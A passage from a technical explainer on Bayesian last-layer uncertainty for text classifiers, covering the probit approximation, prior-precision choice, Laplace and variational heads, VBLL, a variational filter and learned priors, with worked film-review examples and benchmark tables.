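Next, average $\Phi(kz)$ over $z$. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) explains this step in terms of added noise. $\Phi(kz)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian noise term $\varepsilon$ falls below $kz$. If $z$ is also random, then $kz - \varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean $k\mu$ and variance $1 + k^2s^2$, and the probability that it is positive is

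$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\mu}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 s^2}}\right)$$

Finally, change $\Phi$ back into a sigmoid by the same matching:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

The table applies the formula to a text with a logit of 3 and compares it with numerical integration.

| Logit variance $s^2$ | Divisor of the logit | Confidence from the formula | Confidence by integration |
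|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| 16 | 2.70 | 0.752 | 0.753 |

The errors here are at most 0.004, far smaller than the calibration errors in the previous section. The formula moves every probability towards one half but never across it, so the predicted class stays the same.

### Choosing the prior precision

In a direction orthogonal to every training text's features, the curvature is $\lambda$ alone and the variance is $1/\lambda$. The part of a new text's features that lies in such directions, $\phi_\perp$, adds $\lVert\phi_\perp\rVert^2/\lambda$ to the logit variance. When a head has far more features than training texts, most directions are of this kind, so the choice of $\lambda$ largely determines how much the Laplace head lowers its confidence. The film classifier shows this effect when its trained weights stay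 fixed and only $\lambda$ changes.

| Prior precision $\lambda$ | Plain praise: logit variance | Plain praise: probability | Ironic praise: logit variance | Ironic praise: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate head | 0 | 95% | 0 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 95% | 0.15 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 95% | 1.09 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 95% | 10.1 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 95% | 100.1 | 58% |

One way to choose $\lambda$ is to minimise NLL on held-out texts, which uses the same labelled data as temperature scaling and also fits a single number. But if the held-out reviews are all sincere, every value of $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 fits them about equally well, even though the table shows the probability for an ironic review falling from 84% to 58% over that range. According to Daxberger and colleagues, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig found in 2020 that tuning this way tends to leave the model overconfident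 on outliers. They added a term that rewards uncertain predictions on a set of unfamiliar inputs, which requires collecting such inputs.

The other way uses only the training data. It picks the $\lambda$ that gives the training labels the highest marginal likelihood, meaning their probability averaged over every head that the prior allows. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, give the Laplace estimate of this quantity for a model with $M$ weights:

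$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 + \frac{M}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det H$$

With the trained weights fixed, the first term is constant. The second term counts against a large $\lambda$, which would make the trained weights implausible. The last two terms together count against a small $\lambda$, because a very wide prior gives most of its probability to heads that fit the data badly. Setting the derivative to zero gives

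$$\lambda \lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{h_j}{h_j + \lambda}$$

where $h_j$ are the curvatures that the data contribute along the principal directions of $H$. The right-hand side in effect counts the directions that the data determine, since each term is close to 1 when $h_j$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and is 0 when the data contribute nothing.

In the film example, the count is about 1 and the squared weights sum to 4, so $\lambda$ is 0.24 and the ironic review gets 77%. Because the irony and praise weights share one prior, the method in effect assumes that the irony weight is probably about as large as the fitted praise weight. This is a reasonable guess if the features have similar scales and importance, but we can't check it against the training data, which contain no information about irony.

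Daxberger and colleagues recommend the marginal likelihood because they consider it more principled and it needs no held-out labels, although they tuned on held-out NLL in their own text experiments. It isn't always the better choice. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) applied Bayesian inference to LoRA weights on RoBERTa-large and obtained better NLL and calibration from a precision estimated before fine-tuning.

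Changing $\lambda$ after training also breaks an assumption of the derivation, because the trained weights no longer exactly minimize $L$. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) keeps the old weights, treats them as an approximate peak of the posterior, and neglects the first-order term. The sleep-scoring study avoids the problem by keeping the prior from training. A third option is to retrain the head on stored features for each candidate $\lambda$, which takes little compute for a linear layer.

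### When the correction is only temperature scaling

If the logit variance were the same for every text, the binary formula would divide every logit by the same number. That is temperature scaling with

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi s^2}{8}}$$

A logit variance of 1 corresponds to a temperature of 1.18, and a variance of 16 to one of 2.70. The temperatures of 1.32 to 1.52 that Boulila and colleagues fitted to their twelve encoders correspond to constant logit variances of 1.9 to 3.3. The highest temperature in Hu's test, 9.0, would need a variance of about 204. With the right $\lambda$, a Laplace head can produce any temperature above 1. It cannot produce one below 1, so it cannot correct an underconfident classifier.

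Any benefit beyond temperature scaling must therefore come from variance that differs between texts. Temperature scaling always gives two texts with a logit of 3 the same confidence, but a Laplace head can give one 93% and the other 75%. This helps only if the second text is more likely to be misclassified.

Results on images suggest that the varying part can be small. Daxberger and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on images from other collections. The Laplace variant that they found most robust to distribution shift lowered average confidence on these images from 76.1% to 55.7%, but AUROC, which measures how well the classifier tells unfamiliar images from familiar ones, rose only from 92.1% to 92.4%. A high temperature alone would have roughly the same effect.

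### More than two classes

The usual multi-class formula corrects each logit separately and then applies the softmax:

$$p(y = c \mid x, D) \approx \frac{\exp(\tau_c)}{\sum_k \exp(\tau_k)}, \qquad \tau_c = \frac{\mu_c}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s_c^2/8}}$$

Here $s_c^2$ is the variance of the logit for class $c$. If all the logits for a text have the same variance, the formula again gives that text its own temperature. If the variances differ, the predicted class can change.

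The formula ignores correlations between logits, which can change the predicted probabilities a lot. Suppose two classes have logits of 1.5 and −1.5, each with variance 4. If the logits always move together, the gap between them stays at 3 and the first class should get a probability of 0.953. If they vary independently, the gap has variance 8 and that probability should be about 0.81. The formula gives 0.867 in both cases.

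The logits in a softmax head always vary together to some extent, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, a fact Mattei and Loureiro use in one of their proofs. The data therefore cannot determine this shared shift, and its variance comes from the prior alone. The shift has no effect on the exact average, but the formula counts its variance as uncertainty and can needlessly lower confidence on familiar texts.

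Monte Carlo sampling with the full logit covariance avoids this error. For a linear head, sampling the $C$ logits directly gives the same distribution as sampling all $Cd$ weights and takes much less computation. With $K$ samples, the standard error of each probability is at most $0.5/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.05 for 100 samples. Daxberger and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per input in their text experiments.

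The Laplace bridge replaces the Gaussian over logits with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. Its parameters have a simple formula:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{s_c^2}\left(1 - \frac{2}{C} + \frac{e^{\mu_c}}{C^2}\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{-\mu_k}\right)$$

The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. According to *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020), the bridge's main advantage is that it gives a full distribution over the class probabilities without sampling.

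However, the average of that distribution can be a poor prediction. In this basic form of the bridge, if all the logits have the same variance $s_c^2$, it cancels out of the predicted probabilities. The constant $1 - 2/C$ also pulls the probabilities towards an even split. With ten classes, one logit of 3 and nine of 0, the softmax gives the leading class 69%, but the bridge gives it 25% however small the variance is.

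Mucsányi and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, using a version of the bridge that first rescales the logits by their total variance. ECE was 0.0096 with 100 Monte Carlo samples, 0.0121 with the multi-class formula and 0.593 with the bridge. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs. A classifier that is usually right can have an ECE as high as the bridge's only if its confidence is far too low.

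Mucsányi and colleagues also trained classifiers with one sigmoid per class, which let them apply the binary formula to each class and rescale the results to sum to 1. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this gave an ECE of 0.0101, compared with 0.0153 for 1,000 Monte Carlo samples from the same posterior. Sampling should be closer to the exact average, so the formula's lower ECE probably comes from errors that happen to offset some remaining miscalibration. A lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that an approximation of the average is more accurate.

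### The recommended defaults

Daxberger and colleagues tested most combinations of these choices and settled on a default. It is applied after training, treats only the last layer as uncertain, and uses a KFAC covariance from the GGN, a prior precision from the marginal likelihood, and the probit formula for prediction. Treating every weight as uncertain usually worked less well because it tended to underfit. The probit formula offered the best balance of quality and computation, although sampling was sometimes better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

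They also tried the empirical Fisher matrix, which builds the curvature from the gradients at the true labels. It did better than the GGN on unfamiliar inputs but tended to do worse on familiar ones. The variant that lowered confidence so strongly on unfamiliar images used a full empirical Fisher matrix on the last layer, and was slightly less well calibrated on familiar images.

This comparison of designs used only images of digits, clothing and objects, so its ranking may not hold for fine-tuned language models. When classifying text into a few classes, using a full covariance and sampling the logits avoids two of the approximations with little overhead.

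### One peak, a Gaussian shape and the trained point

For a linear head on fixed features, the loss $L$ is strictly convex when $\lambda$ is above zero, so the posterior has exactly one peak. The common objection that a Laplace approximation describes only one of a neural network's many posterior peaks therefore doesn't apply to the head. The full network's other peaks correspond to different backbones, which last-layer Laplace leaves out.

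The Gaussian shape is a more serious limitation, and *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) identifies it as the main limit on the approximation's quality. A Gaussian fits worst when the head separates the training texts perfectly, because the posterior is then lopsided. Increasing the weights lowers the posterior density only slightly, but reducing them soon makes the training labels much less probable.

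Suppose all 100 sincere film reviews have labels that match their praise feature, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The trained praise weight is then about 4.0, and the Laplace approximation gives it a standard deviation of 1.2. Two standard deviations from the peak, the Gaussian's density is 14% of its maximum on both sides, while the true posterior's is 37% on the upper side and 0.02% on the lower side. The approximation therefore averages over small weights that the data have practically ruled out, and lowers confidence on familiar reviews more than the exact posterior would.

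The result also depends on where training stopped. Fine-tuning often ends before the loss reaches its minimum, so the loss still has a slope, which the derivation assumes is zero. Training the head further on stored features can fix this, but it can also enlarge the weights, which changes the curvature. If weaker weight decay and longer training had doubled the praise weight in the earlier example from 2 to 4, the training logits would be 6 instead of 3, and $p(1-p)$ would fall from 0.045 to 0.0025. The logit variance for plain praise would then rise from 0.20 to 1.45 with $\lambda = 1$. This extra variance would undo only a small part of the overconfidence caused by the extra training, and the Laplace head would give the review a probability of 99.2%, compared with 94.7% for the head with the smaller weight.

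Two networks that compute the same function can have different Laplace posteriors. Pal and Rai study networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number changes no predictions, but it does change the marginal likelihood, the precision chosen using it, and the resulting logit variance. To fix this, they rescale the network to a standard form, with a fixed ratio between the weights into and out of each unit, before fitting the approximation.

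A last-layer head has a milder version of the problem. If all the features are divided by 10 and the head's weights are multiplied by 10, choosing $\lambda$ again by marginal likelihood lowers it by a factor of 100 and leaves the logit variance unchanged. But if individual features are rescaled by different amounts, a single $\lambda$ cannot compensate for all of them, and the logit variance changes. Many decoder models multiply each feature by its own learned factor just before the head, so the logit variance depends on relative feature scales that are partly arbitrary.

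## How is a variational head trained?

Like a Laplace head, a variational head usually has a Gaussian over its weights, but variational inference adjusts the Gaussian's centre and spread during training to bring it as close to the posterior as its shape allows. This requires a different training loss, so at least the head of a finished model must be retrained.

### The evidence lower bound

Call the adjustable distribution $q(W)$. The usual measure of how far it is from another distribution $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two densities over weights drawn from $q$:

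$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(W)}{p(W)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The aim is to minimise the divergence from $q$ to the posterior, but nobody can compute this directly, because the posterior's density contains the unknown marginal likelihood $p(D)$. Writing the posterior as $p(D \mid W)\,p(W)/p(D)$ and rearranging gives

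$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid W)] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior})$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) by some amount lowers the divergence of $q$ from the posterior by the same amount. The evidence is the marginal likelihood, and the ELBO is a lower bound on its logarithm because the last term is never negative. The first term of the ELBO is higher when heads drawn from $q$ fit the training labels well. The second term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior.

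The film review classifier shows how the result differs from a Laplace approximation. In the lopsided case from the previous section, there are 100 sincere reviews, their labels all match the praise feature, and the prior precision $\lambda$ is 0.1.

| Distribution over the praise weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability for plain praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 4.0 | 1.2 | 98.8% |
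| Gaussian with the highest ELBO | 4.8 | 1.1 | 99.7% |
| Exact posterior | 4.8 | 1.5 | 99.7% |

The variational Gaussian moves away from the small weights that the data have practically ruled out, and here it gives almost exactly the right probability, but its standard deviation is too small. The KL divergence averages over $q$, so it heavily penalises a $q$ that gives probability to weights where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises one that misses part of the posterior. Variational posteriors therefore tend to be too narrow. For the irony weight, about which the data contain no information, the best $q$ is the prior, as with Laplace.

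### Bayes by Backprop

With a softmax, the first term of the ELBO has no exact formula. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) estimates it by sampling. Its method, Bayes by Backprop, was developed for whole networks but works the same way for a head alone. Each weight has an independent Gaussian with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $u_j$. This doubles the number of parameters, so the 28-emotion head of Inoshita and Ueno would have 43,064 instead of 21,532.

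Sampling creates a difficulty for gradient descent. The loss depends on a random draw, and the distribution of the draw depends on the very parameters that training has to adjust. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing each sampled weight as

$$w_j = \mu_j + u_j\, \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

All the randomness is now in $\varepsilon_j$, whose distribution is fixed, so the gradient can pass through the formula to $\mu_j$ and $u_j$. One training step goes as follows:

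1. Draw a value of $\varepsilon_j$ for every weight in the head.
2. Compute the weights $w_j$, with $u_j = \log(1 + e^{\rho_j})$. Training adjusts $\rho_j$, which can take any value, while $u_j$ stays positive.
3. Classify a batch of texts with this sampled head, and add the batch's share of the KL penalty to the cross-entropy.
4. Compute the gradient $g_j$ of the cross-entropy for each weight by ordinary backpropagation. The gradient for $\mu_j$ is $g_j$ itself, and the gradient for $u_j$ is $g_j\varepsilon_j$.
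5. Add the gradients of the KL penalty and update $\mu_j$ and $\rho_j$.

The head learns its uncertainty through the product $g_j\varepsilon_j$. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of $\mu_j$, the gradient $g_j$ has the same sign as $\varepsilon_j$, so the product is positive on average and training reduces $u_j$. This average equals $u_j$ times the curvature of the loss, averaged over $q$. The variational head's spread therefore also depends on curvature, but the curvature is measured across the range of plausible weights.

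With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$, the KL penalty pushes in the other direction:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \Big[\lambda \mu_j^2 + \lambda u_j^2 - 1 - \log(\lambda u_j^2)\Big]$$

The term in $\mu_j^2$ is ordinary weight decay on the means, as *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out. The terms in $u_j$ pull each standard deviation towards the prior's, $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

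Because its Gaussians are independent, the variational head can give too little variance to unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, as a diagonal Laplace approximation can. If the true posterior is Gaussian, the two methods produce the same variances.

Blundell and colleagues used a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, both centred on zero, so that most weights stay small while a few can grow. They chose the two widths by cross-validation, because learning them from the training loss gave worse results. A prior has only a few parameters and can change faster than the weights, so it soon fits the poor initial weights, and the penalty then keeps the weights near those values. The Laplace approach can choose $\lambda$ from the training data without this problem, because it does so after the weights are trained.

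### Scaling down the KL penalty

The KL penalty appears once in the ELBO for the whole training set, so its correct weight is $1/N$ when the loss is an average over $N$ texts. Within one pass over the data, the penalty can be split among the batches in different ways. Blundell and colleagues had good results with a schedule that gives the first batch about half the penalty, the second a quarter, and so on, so that the data influence the later batches much more than the penalty does.

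A different change is to multiply the whole penalty by a factor $\beta$ below 1, which Harrison and colleagues describe as common in Bayesian deep learning. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid W)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

Dividing this by $\beta$ doesn't change which $q$ is best, and shows that the factor has the same effect as counting every training text $1/\beta$ times. With $\beta = 0.1$, 100 film reviews count as 1,000. In the example with weights (2, 0) and $\lambda = 1$, the variance of the praise weight would fall from about 0.09 to 0.01 if its mean stayed at 2. The mean would probably grow, because weight decay is part of the penalty and a smaller $\beta$ weakens it. When $\beta$ is zero, the distribution can shrink to a point-estimate head trained without weight decay.

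The irony weight is an exception. Only the KL penalty affects its distribution, so its best variance is 1 for any positive $\beta$. But a small $\beta$ weakens the pull towards 1, and training may end before the variance has moved far from its initial value. The head's uncertainty about unfamiliar text then depends on that initial value.

Test data similar to the training data may be little help in choosing $\beta$. Harrison and colleagues tried four values from 1 to 0.001 with their variational head on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and NLL stayed between 0.160 and 0.168 without a trend. Choosing $\lambda$ for a Laplace head is similarly difficult.

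### VBLL, a bound without sampling

Sampling makes the gradients noisy. Variational Bayesian Last Layers (VBLL), by Harrison and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the sampled term with a formula. Each class $k$ has its own Gaussian over its row of weights, with mean $\bar{w}_k$ and covariance $S_k$. This covariance can be full, but VBLL ignores correlations between the weights of different classes.

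The logits for a text are then Gaussian, with means $m_k = \bar{w}_k^\top \phi$ and variances $s_k^2 = \phi^\top S_k \phi$. (VBLL can add a learned noise variance to each logit, which is left out here.) If the true class is $y$, the expected log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y)] = m_y - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_k e^{z_k}\Big]$$

The first part is exact, but the second has no formula. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of $e^{z_k}$ for a Gaussian logit is $\exp(m_k + s_k^2/2)$. Together they give the term that VBLL maximises for each text:

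$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y)] \;\ge\; m_y - \log \sum_k \exp\!\big(m_k + \tfrac{1}{2}s_k^2\big)$$

This is the second use of Jensen's inequality. The first produces the ELBO by moving the logarithm inside the average over heads in $\log p(D)$. VBLL therefore maximises a lower bound on the ELBO, which is itself a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. Its training loss is deterministic, but prediction still averages the softmax over sampled logits.

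A two-class case shows how loose the second step is. Suppose the true class has a mean logit of 2 and the other a mean logit of 0, and the two logits are independent, each with variance 1.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood with no variance | −0.13 |
| Expected log-likelihood, second-order estimate | −0.23 |
| Expected log-likelihood, numerical integration | −0.24 |
| VBLL term | −0.63 |

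The second-order estimate uses the gap between the logits, which has mean 2 and variance 2. At the mean gap, the log-likelihood has a downward curvature of $p(1-p) = 0.105$. Uncertainty about the weights lowers the average log-likelihood by half the variance times this curvature, which is about 0.11. The VBLL penalty for the same uncertainty is 0.50.

### What the loose bound does to the learned variance

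Since training weighs this cost against the KL penalty, overcharging for variance makes the learned variance too small. Increasing $s_k^2$ slightly reduces the VBLL term at a rate of $\tilde{p}_k/2$, where $\tilde{p}$ is the softmax of $m_k + s_k^2/2$. It reduces the expected log-likelihood at a rate of only about $p_k(1-p_k)/2$. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$, the best covariance under the VBLL objective satisfies

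$$S_k^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_i \tilde{p}_{ik}\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

The Laplace approximation has nearly the same formula for the weights of one class, but with $p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$ in place of $\tilde{p}_{ik}$. If a head assigns a text to class $k$ with 99% confidence, that text counts 0.99 towards the precision under VBLL and 0.0099 under Laplace. A borderline text counts 0.5 under VBLL and 0.25 under Laplace, so the distortion comes mostly from texts that the head classifies confidently.

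In a two-logit version of the film classifier with $\lambda = 1$, the data would add about 112 to the curvature for each class's praise weight, compared with 10 under Laplace, so the weight's variance would be about 0.009 instead of 0.09. The irony weights would keep their prior variance of 1. VBLL can therefore still assign more uncertainty to unfamiliar text than to familiar text, but averaging over its heads corrects little of the overconfidence on familiar text.

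If the backbone trains at the same time, it can also reduce the penalty by producing smaller features, which lower $\phi^\top S_k \phi$. These features also give smaller logits and less extreme probabilities. Some of VBLL's effect on calibration may come from this regularisation, which would remain even if the user discarded the variance after training. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds exist, and they chose theirs for its simplicity.

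### Joint training, frozen features and image results

VBLL can train the backbone and the head's distribution together, with ordinary weight decay on the backbone. It can also start from a trained model, freeze the features, and fit only the distribution, using the model's head as the initial mean. A flexible backbone could in principle adapt until the head's posterior became far too narrow, but Harrison and colleagues report that noise from small-batch training prevented this in practice.

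The paper also describes a generative version, which models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution with an uncertain mean rather than learning boundaries between classes. It classifies a text by how well its features fit each distribution. The logits are quadratic in the features, and the class probabilities can be computed without sampling. The paper restricts this version to diagonal covariances to keep the computation manageable.

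The paper's main classification tests used one image network, Wide ResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Head | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate | 0.028 | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.941 |
| VBLL, joint training | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| VBLL, frozen features | 0.024 | 0.176 | 0.063 | 0.831 |
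| Generative VBLL, joint training | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.051 | 0.945 |
| Generative VBLL, frozen features | 0.035 | 0.533 | 0.186 | 3.026 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.210 | 1.048 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.127 | 1.611 |

On CIFAR-10, VBLL's ECE differs from the point-estimate head's by no more than the run-to-run variation. The gain on CIFAR-100 is clearer, with ECE falling 63%, from 0.107 to 0.040, but the table has no temperature-scaled baseline. A single temperature achieved about the same percentage reduction on the least improved of Hu's six models. Joint training gave a lower ECE than frozen features but a higher NLL, so it is unclear which is better. The generative version clearly needs joint training, because ordinary classifier training does not push features to form Gaussian clusters.

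Last-layer Laplace was the best of these heads on CIFAR-10 but the worst calibrated on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was slightly above its error rate of 19.6%. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE that high, so the variance was probably too large, and a different prior precision might have helped. The Bayes by Backprop result is also weak evidence about the method in general, because Harrison and colleagues weighted its KL penalty at 50, compared with 1 for VBLL. In their one text experiment, VBLL had lower ECE and NLL than an ordinary network when there were few training reviews.

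### A variational filter with closed-form updates

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the variational approach but replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so the head needs no gradient descent. Class $k$ has a score $a_k = w_k^\top \phi$, and its probability of "yes" is $\Phi(a_k)$, with the same $\Phi$ as in the probit approximation.

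Asking a separate yes/no question for each class can produce inconsistent answers. With scores of 1 and −1 for two classes, the model gives a probability of 0.708 to "yes" for the first class only and 0.025 to "yes" for the second only. The remaining 0.267 is the probability of "yes" for both or for neither. Marković and colleagues obtain proper class probabilities by requiring exactly one "yes", which gives the first class 0.708/0.733, or 97%. This requirement always raises the probability of a class above its value under the separate questions, so an ELBO for the questions is also a valid lower bound for the classifier, although, like VBLL's bound, it is not tight.

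The separate questions are useful because each behaves like a linear regression with a hidden target. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever $a_k$ plus standard Gaussian noise is positive. If the noisy values were known, Bayesian linear regression would give the exact posterior. Since only their signs are known, the method alternates between two steps:

1. For each text and class, compute the expected noisy value $t_{ik}$, given the current mean weights and the label. For a score of 2, this is 2.06 if the label is "yes" and −0.37 if it is "no", so a wrong answer produces a target far from the score.
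2. Update the precision $\Lambda$ and the mean weights $\mu_k$ by regression on those targets:

$$\Lambda = \Lambda_{\text{old}} + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \mu_k = \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\Lambda_{\text{old}}\,\mu_{k,\text{old}} + \sum_i t_{ik}\,\phi_i\Big)$$

The precision $\Lambda$ doesn't depend on the labels or the class, so all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma = \Lambda^{-1}$, and only the means change as the two steps repeat. An extra rescaling step speeds up convergence without changing the result.

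The shared covariance has a drawback for text classification, where some labels are often rare. A class with three training examples gets the same weight variance as one with three thousand. Marković and colleagues list class imbalance among the method's limitations.

### Process noise

Every text adds its full $\phi\phi^\top$ to the precision, however confidently the head classifies it, so the posterior would narrow even faster than VBLL's. The method also goes through the training set repeatedly without resetting the posterior. On a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs, the typical run reached its best validation score after 686 passes. By then, a plain Bayesian update would have treated the dataset as about 700,000 separate photographs.

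To prevent this, Marković and colleagues treat the head's weights as a quantity that drifts slowly over time. Before each batch, they add a small amount of process noise $q_0$ to the variance of every weight, as a Kalman filter does when it tracks a moving object. If each batch contributes a precision $b$ in some direction, the variance in that direction settles at

$$\Sigma^* = \frac{q_0}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4}{b\,q_0}} - 1\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q_0}{b}} \quad \text{when } b\,q_0 \text{ is small}$$

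With $b = 100$, a starting variance of 1 and no process noise, the variance falls to 0.00001 after 1,000 batches. With $q_0 = 0.0001$, it settles near 0.00095. In a direction that no training example covers, the variance rises by $q_0$ with every batch. The noise also reduces the influence of older batches. Here, a batch influences the mean weights for roughly ten further batches, which is useful when the backbone is still changing and old features are out of date.

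The final spread thus depends on $q_0$ and the batches rather than on how many distinct texts the head has seen. Marković and colleagues choose $q_0$ by validation NLL on familiar data, which has the same weakness as choosing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ that way. They derive that $q_0$ should be inversely proportional to the square of the number of training steps, and going from 781 steps to 5,004 reduced it by a factor of 41. When $q_0$ is too large, NLL reaches its minimum partway through training and then rises.

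Prediction uses the exact average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian score, which also appeared in the probit approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(a_k)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \phi^\top(\Sigma + q_0 I)\phi}}\right)$$

The divisor is the same for every class. Each input therefore has its own temperature, and the predicted class never changes.

### How the filter compares

Marković and colleagues tested the filter only on images, using DINOv3 backbones in four sizes. They compared it with VBLL and with a point-estimate head after temperature scaling, and tuned all three by the same procedure. The table gives results for the largest backbone. They froze its features in every test except those on ImageNet, where they fine-tuned the whole network.

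| Test | Temperature scaling | VBLL | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, accuracy | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Car models, NLL | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
| Pet breeds, NLL | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.203 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet, NLL | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| Four shifted versions of ImageNet, mean NLL | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
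| House numbers accepted as CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The last row uses a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the genuine CIFAR-10 photographs. With this backbone, the filter had the best accuracy and NLL on all five datasets in the main comparison, which included the cars and pets. With the smallest backbone, it had a higher NLL than temperature scaling on three of the five. All methods used settings tuned for the largest backbone, so the results with the smallest may understate how well any of them can perform.

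Most of the filter's advantage on cars cannot come from uncertainty about the weights. The divisor leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the extra 4.5 points of accuracy come from better mean weights, and higher accuracy also lowers NLL. Marković and colleagues also make the point about accuracy. They report the Brier score, which likewise improves with accuracy, but not ECE. A stricter test of the variance would keep the filter's mean weights and replace its divisor with one fitted temperature. The result on house numbers is better evidence that the variance helps, because the three heads had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

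With the largest backbone, VBLL didn't achieve a lower NLL than temperature scaling on any of the five datasets. The tuning may partly explain this, because on all five the search gave VBLL's KL penalty a weight at least ten times smaller than $1/N$, which makes the head behave much like a point-estimate head. VBLL also used diagonal covariances in this comparison, while the filter used a full covariance. A full-covariance VBLL might have done better, especially on unfamiliar images.

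### Learned priors

A Gaussian centred on zero is a convenient prior, but there is little reason to think it describes good classification weights. Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, learn the prior from the training data instead. If training can choose both the prior and $q$ freely, the best choice is to make them equal. The KL penalty is then zero, and the objective reduces to

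$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid W)]$$

This is the same objective as $\beta = 0$, under which a Gaussian would shrink to a point. Villecroze and colleagues use a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms Gaussian noise into sampled weights and can be run in reverse. They argue that this invertibility keeps the distribution from collapsing and maintains some variety among the heads. Invertibility rules out an exact point, but the flow can still compress the noise into an arbitrarily small region. The remaining variety therefore probably depends on the network's design and on when training stops.

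Training the flow and the backbone together was slow and unstable for larger classifiers. For those, Villecroze and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier, then discarded its head and fitted the flow on the frozen features.

In tests on small images, the learned prior gave no consistent benefit. The flow's ECE was 0.06 on CIFAR-10, against 0.05 for the ordinary network, and 0.02 on house numbers, against 0.03. Its AUROC for separating house numbers from unfamiliar photographs was 0.86, while last-layer Laplace reached 0.92. The Laplace head in these tests had an ECE of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 despite 93% accuracy, so its average confidence was about 23%. Confidence this low suggests that the prior precision was badly chosen, so beating this baseline on calibration is not strong evidence for the flow.

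In *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) also generate the weights with a neural network. They sample from the posterior with a diffusion model, which turns noise into samples through many small steps. They expect flexible priors to help most with outliers and other data that a Gaussian describes poorly, and they tested the idea on regression and image classification.

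## What do ensembles and other sampling methods add?

Laplace and variational heads describe the posterior with a formula. Ensembles and sampling methods collect a finite number of trained weight settings instead, and average their predictions. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a whole model, typically five to ten, trained separately on the same data. These copies, called members, differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the training texts. With $\theta_m$ for all the weights of member $m$, the ensemble's prediction is

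$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

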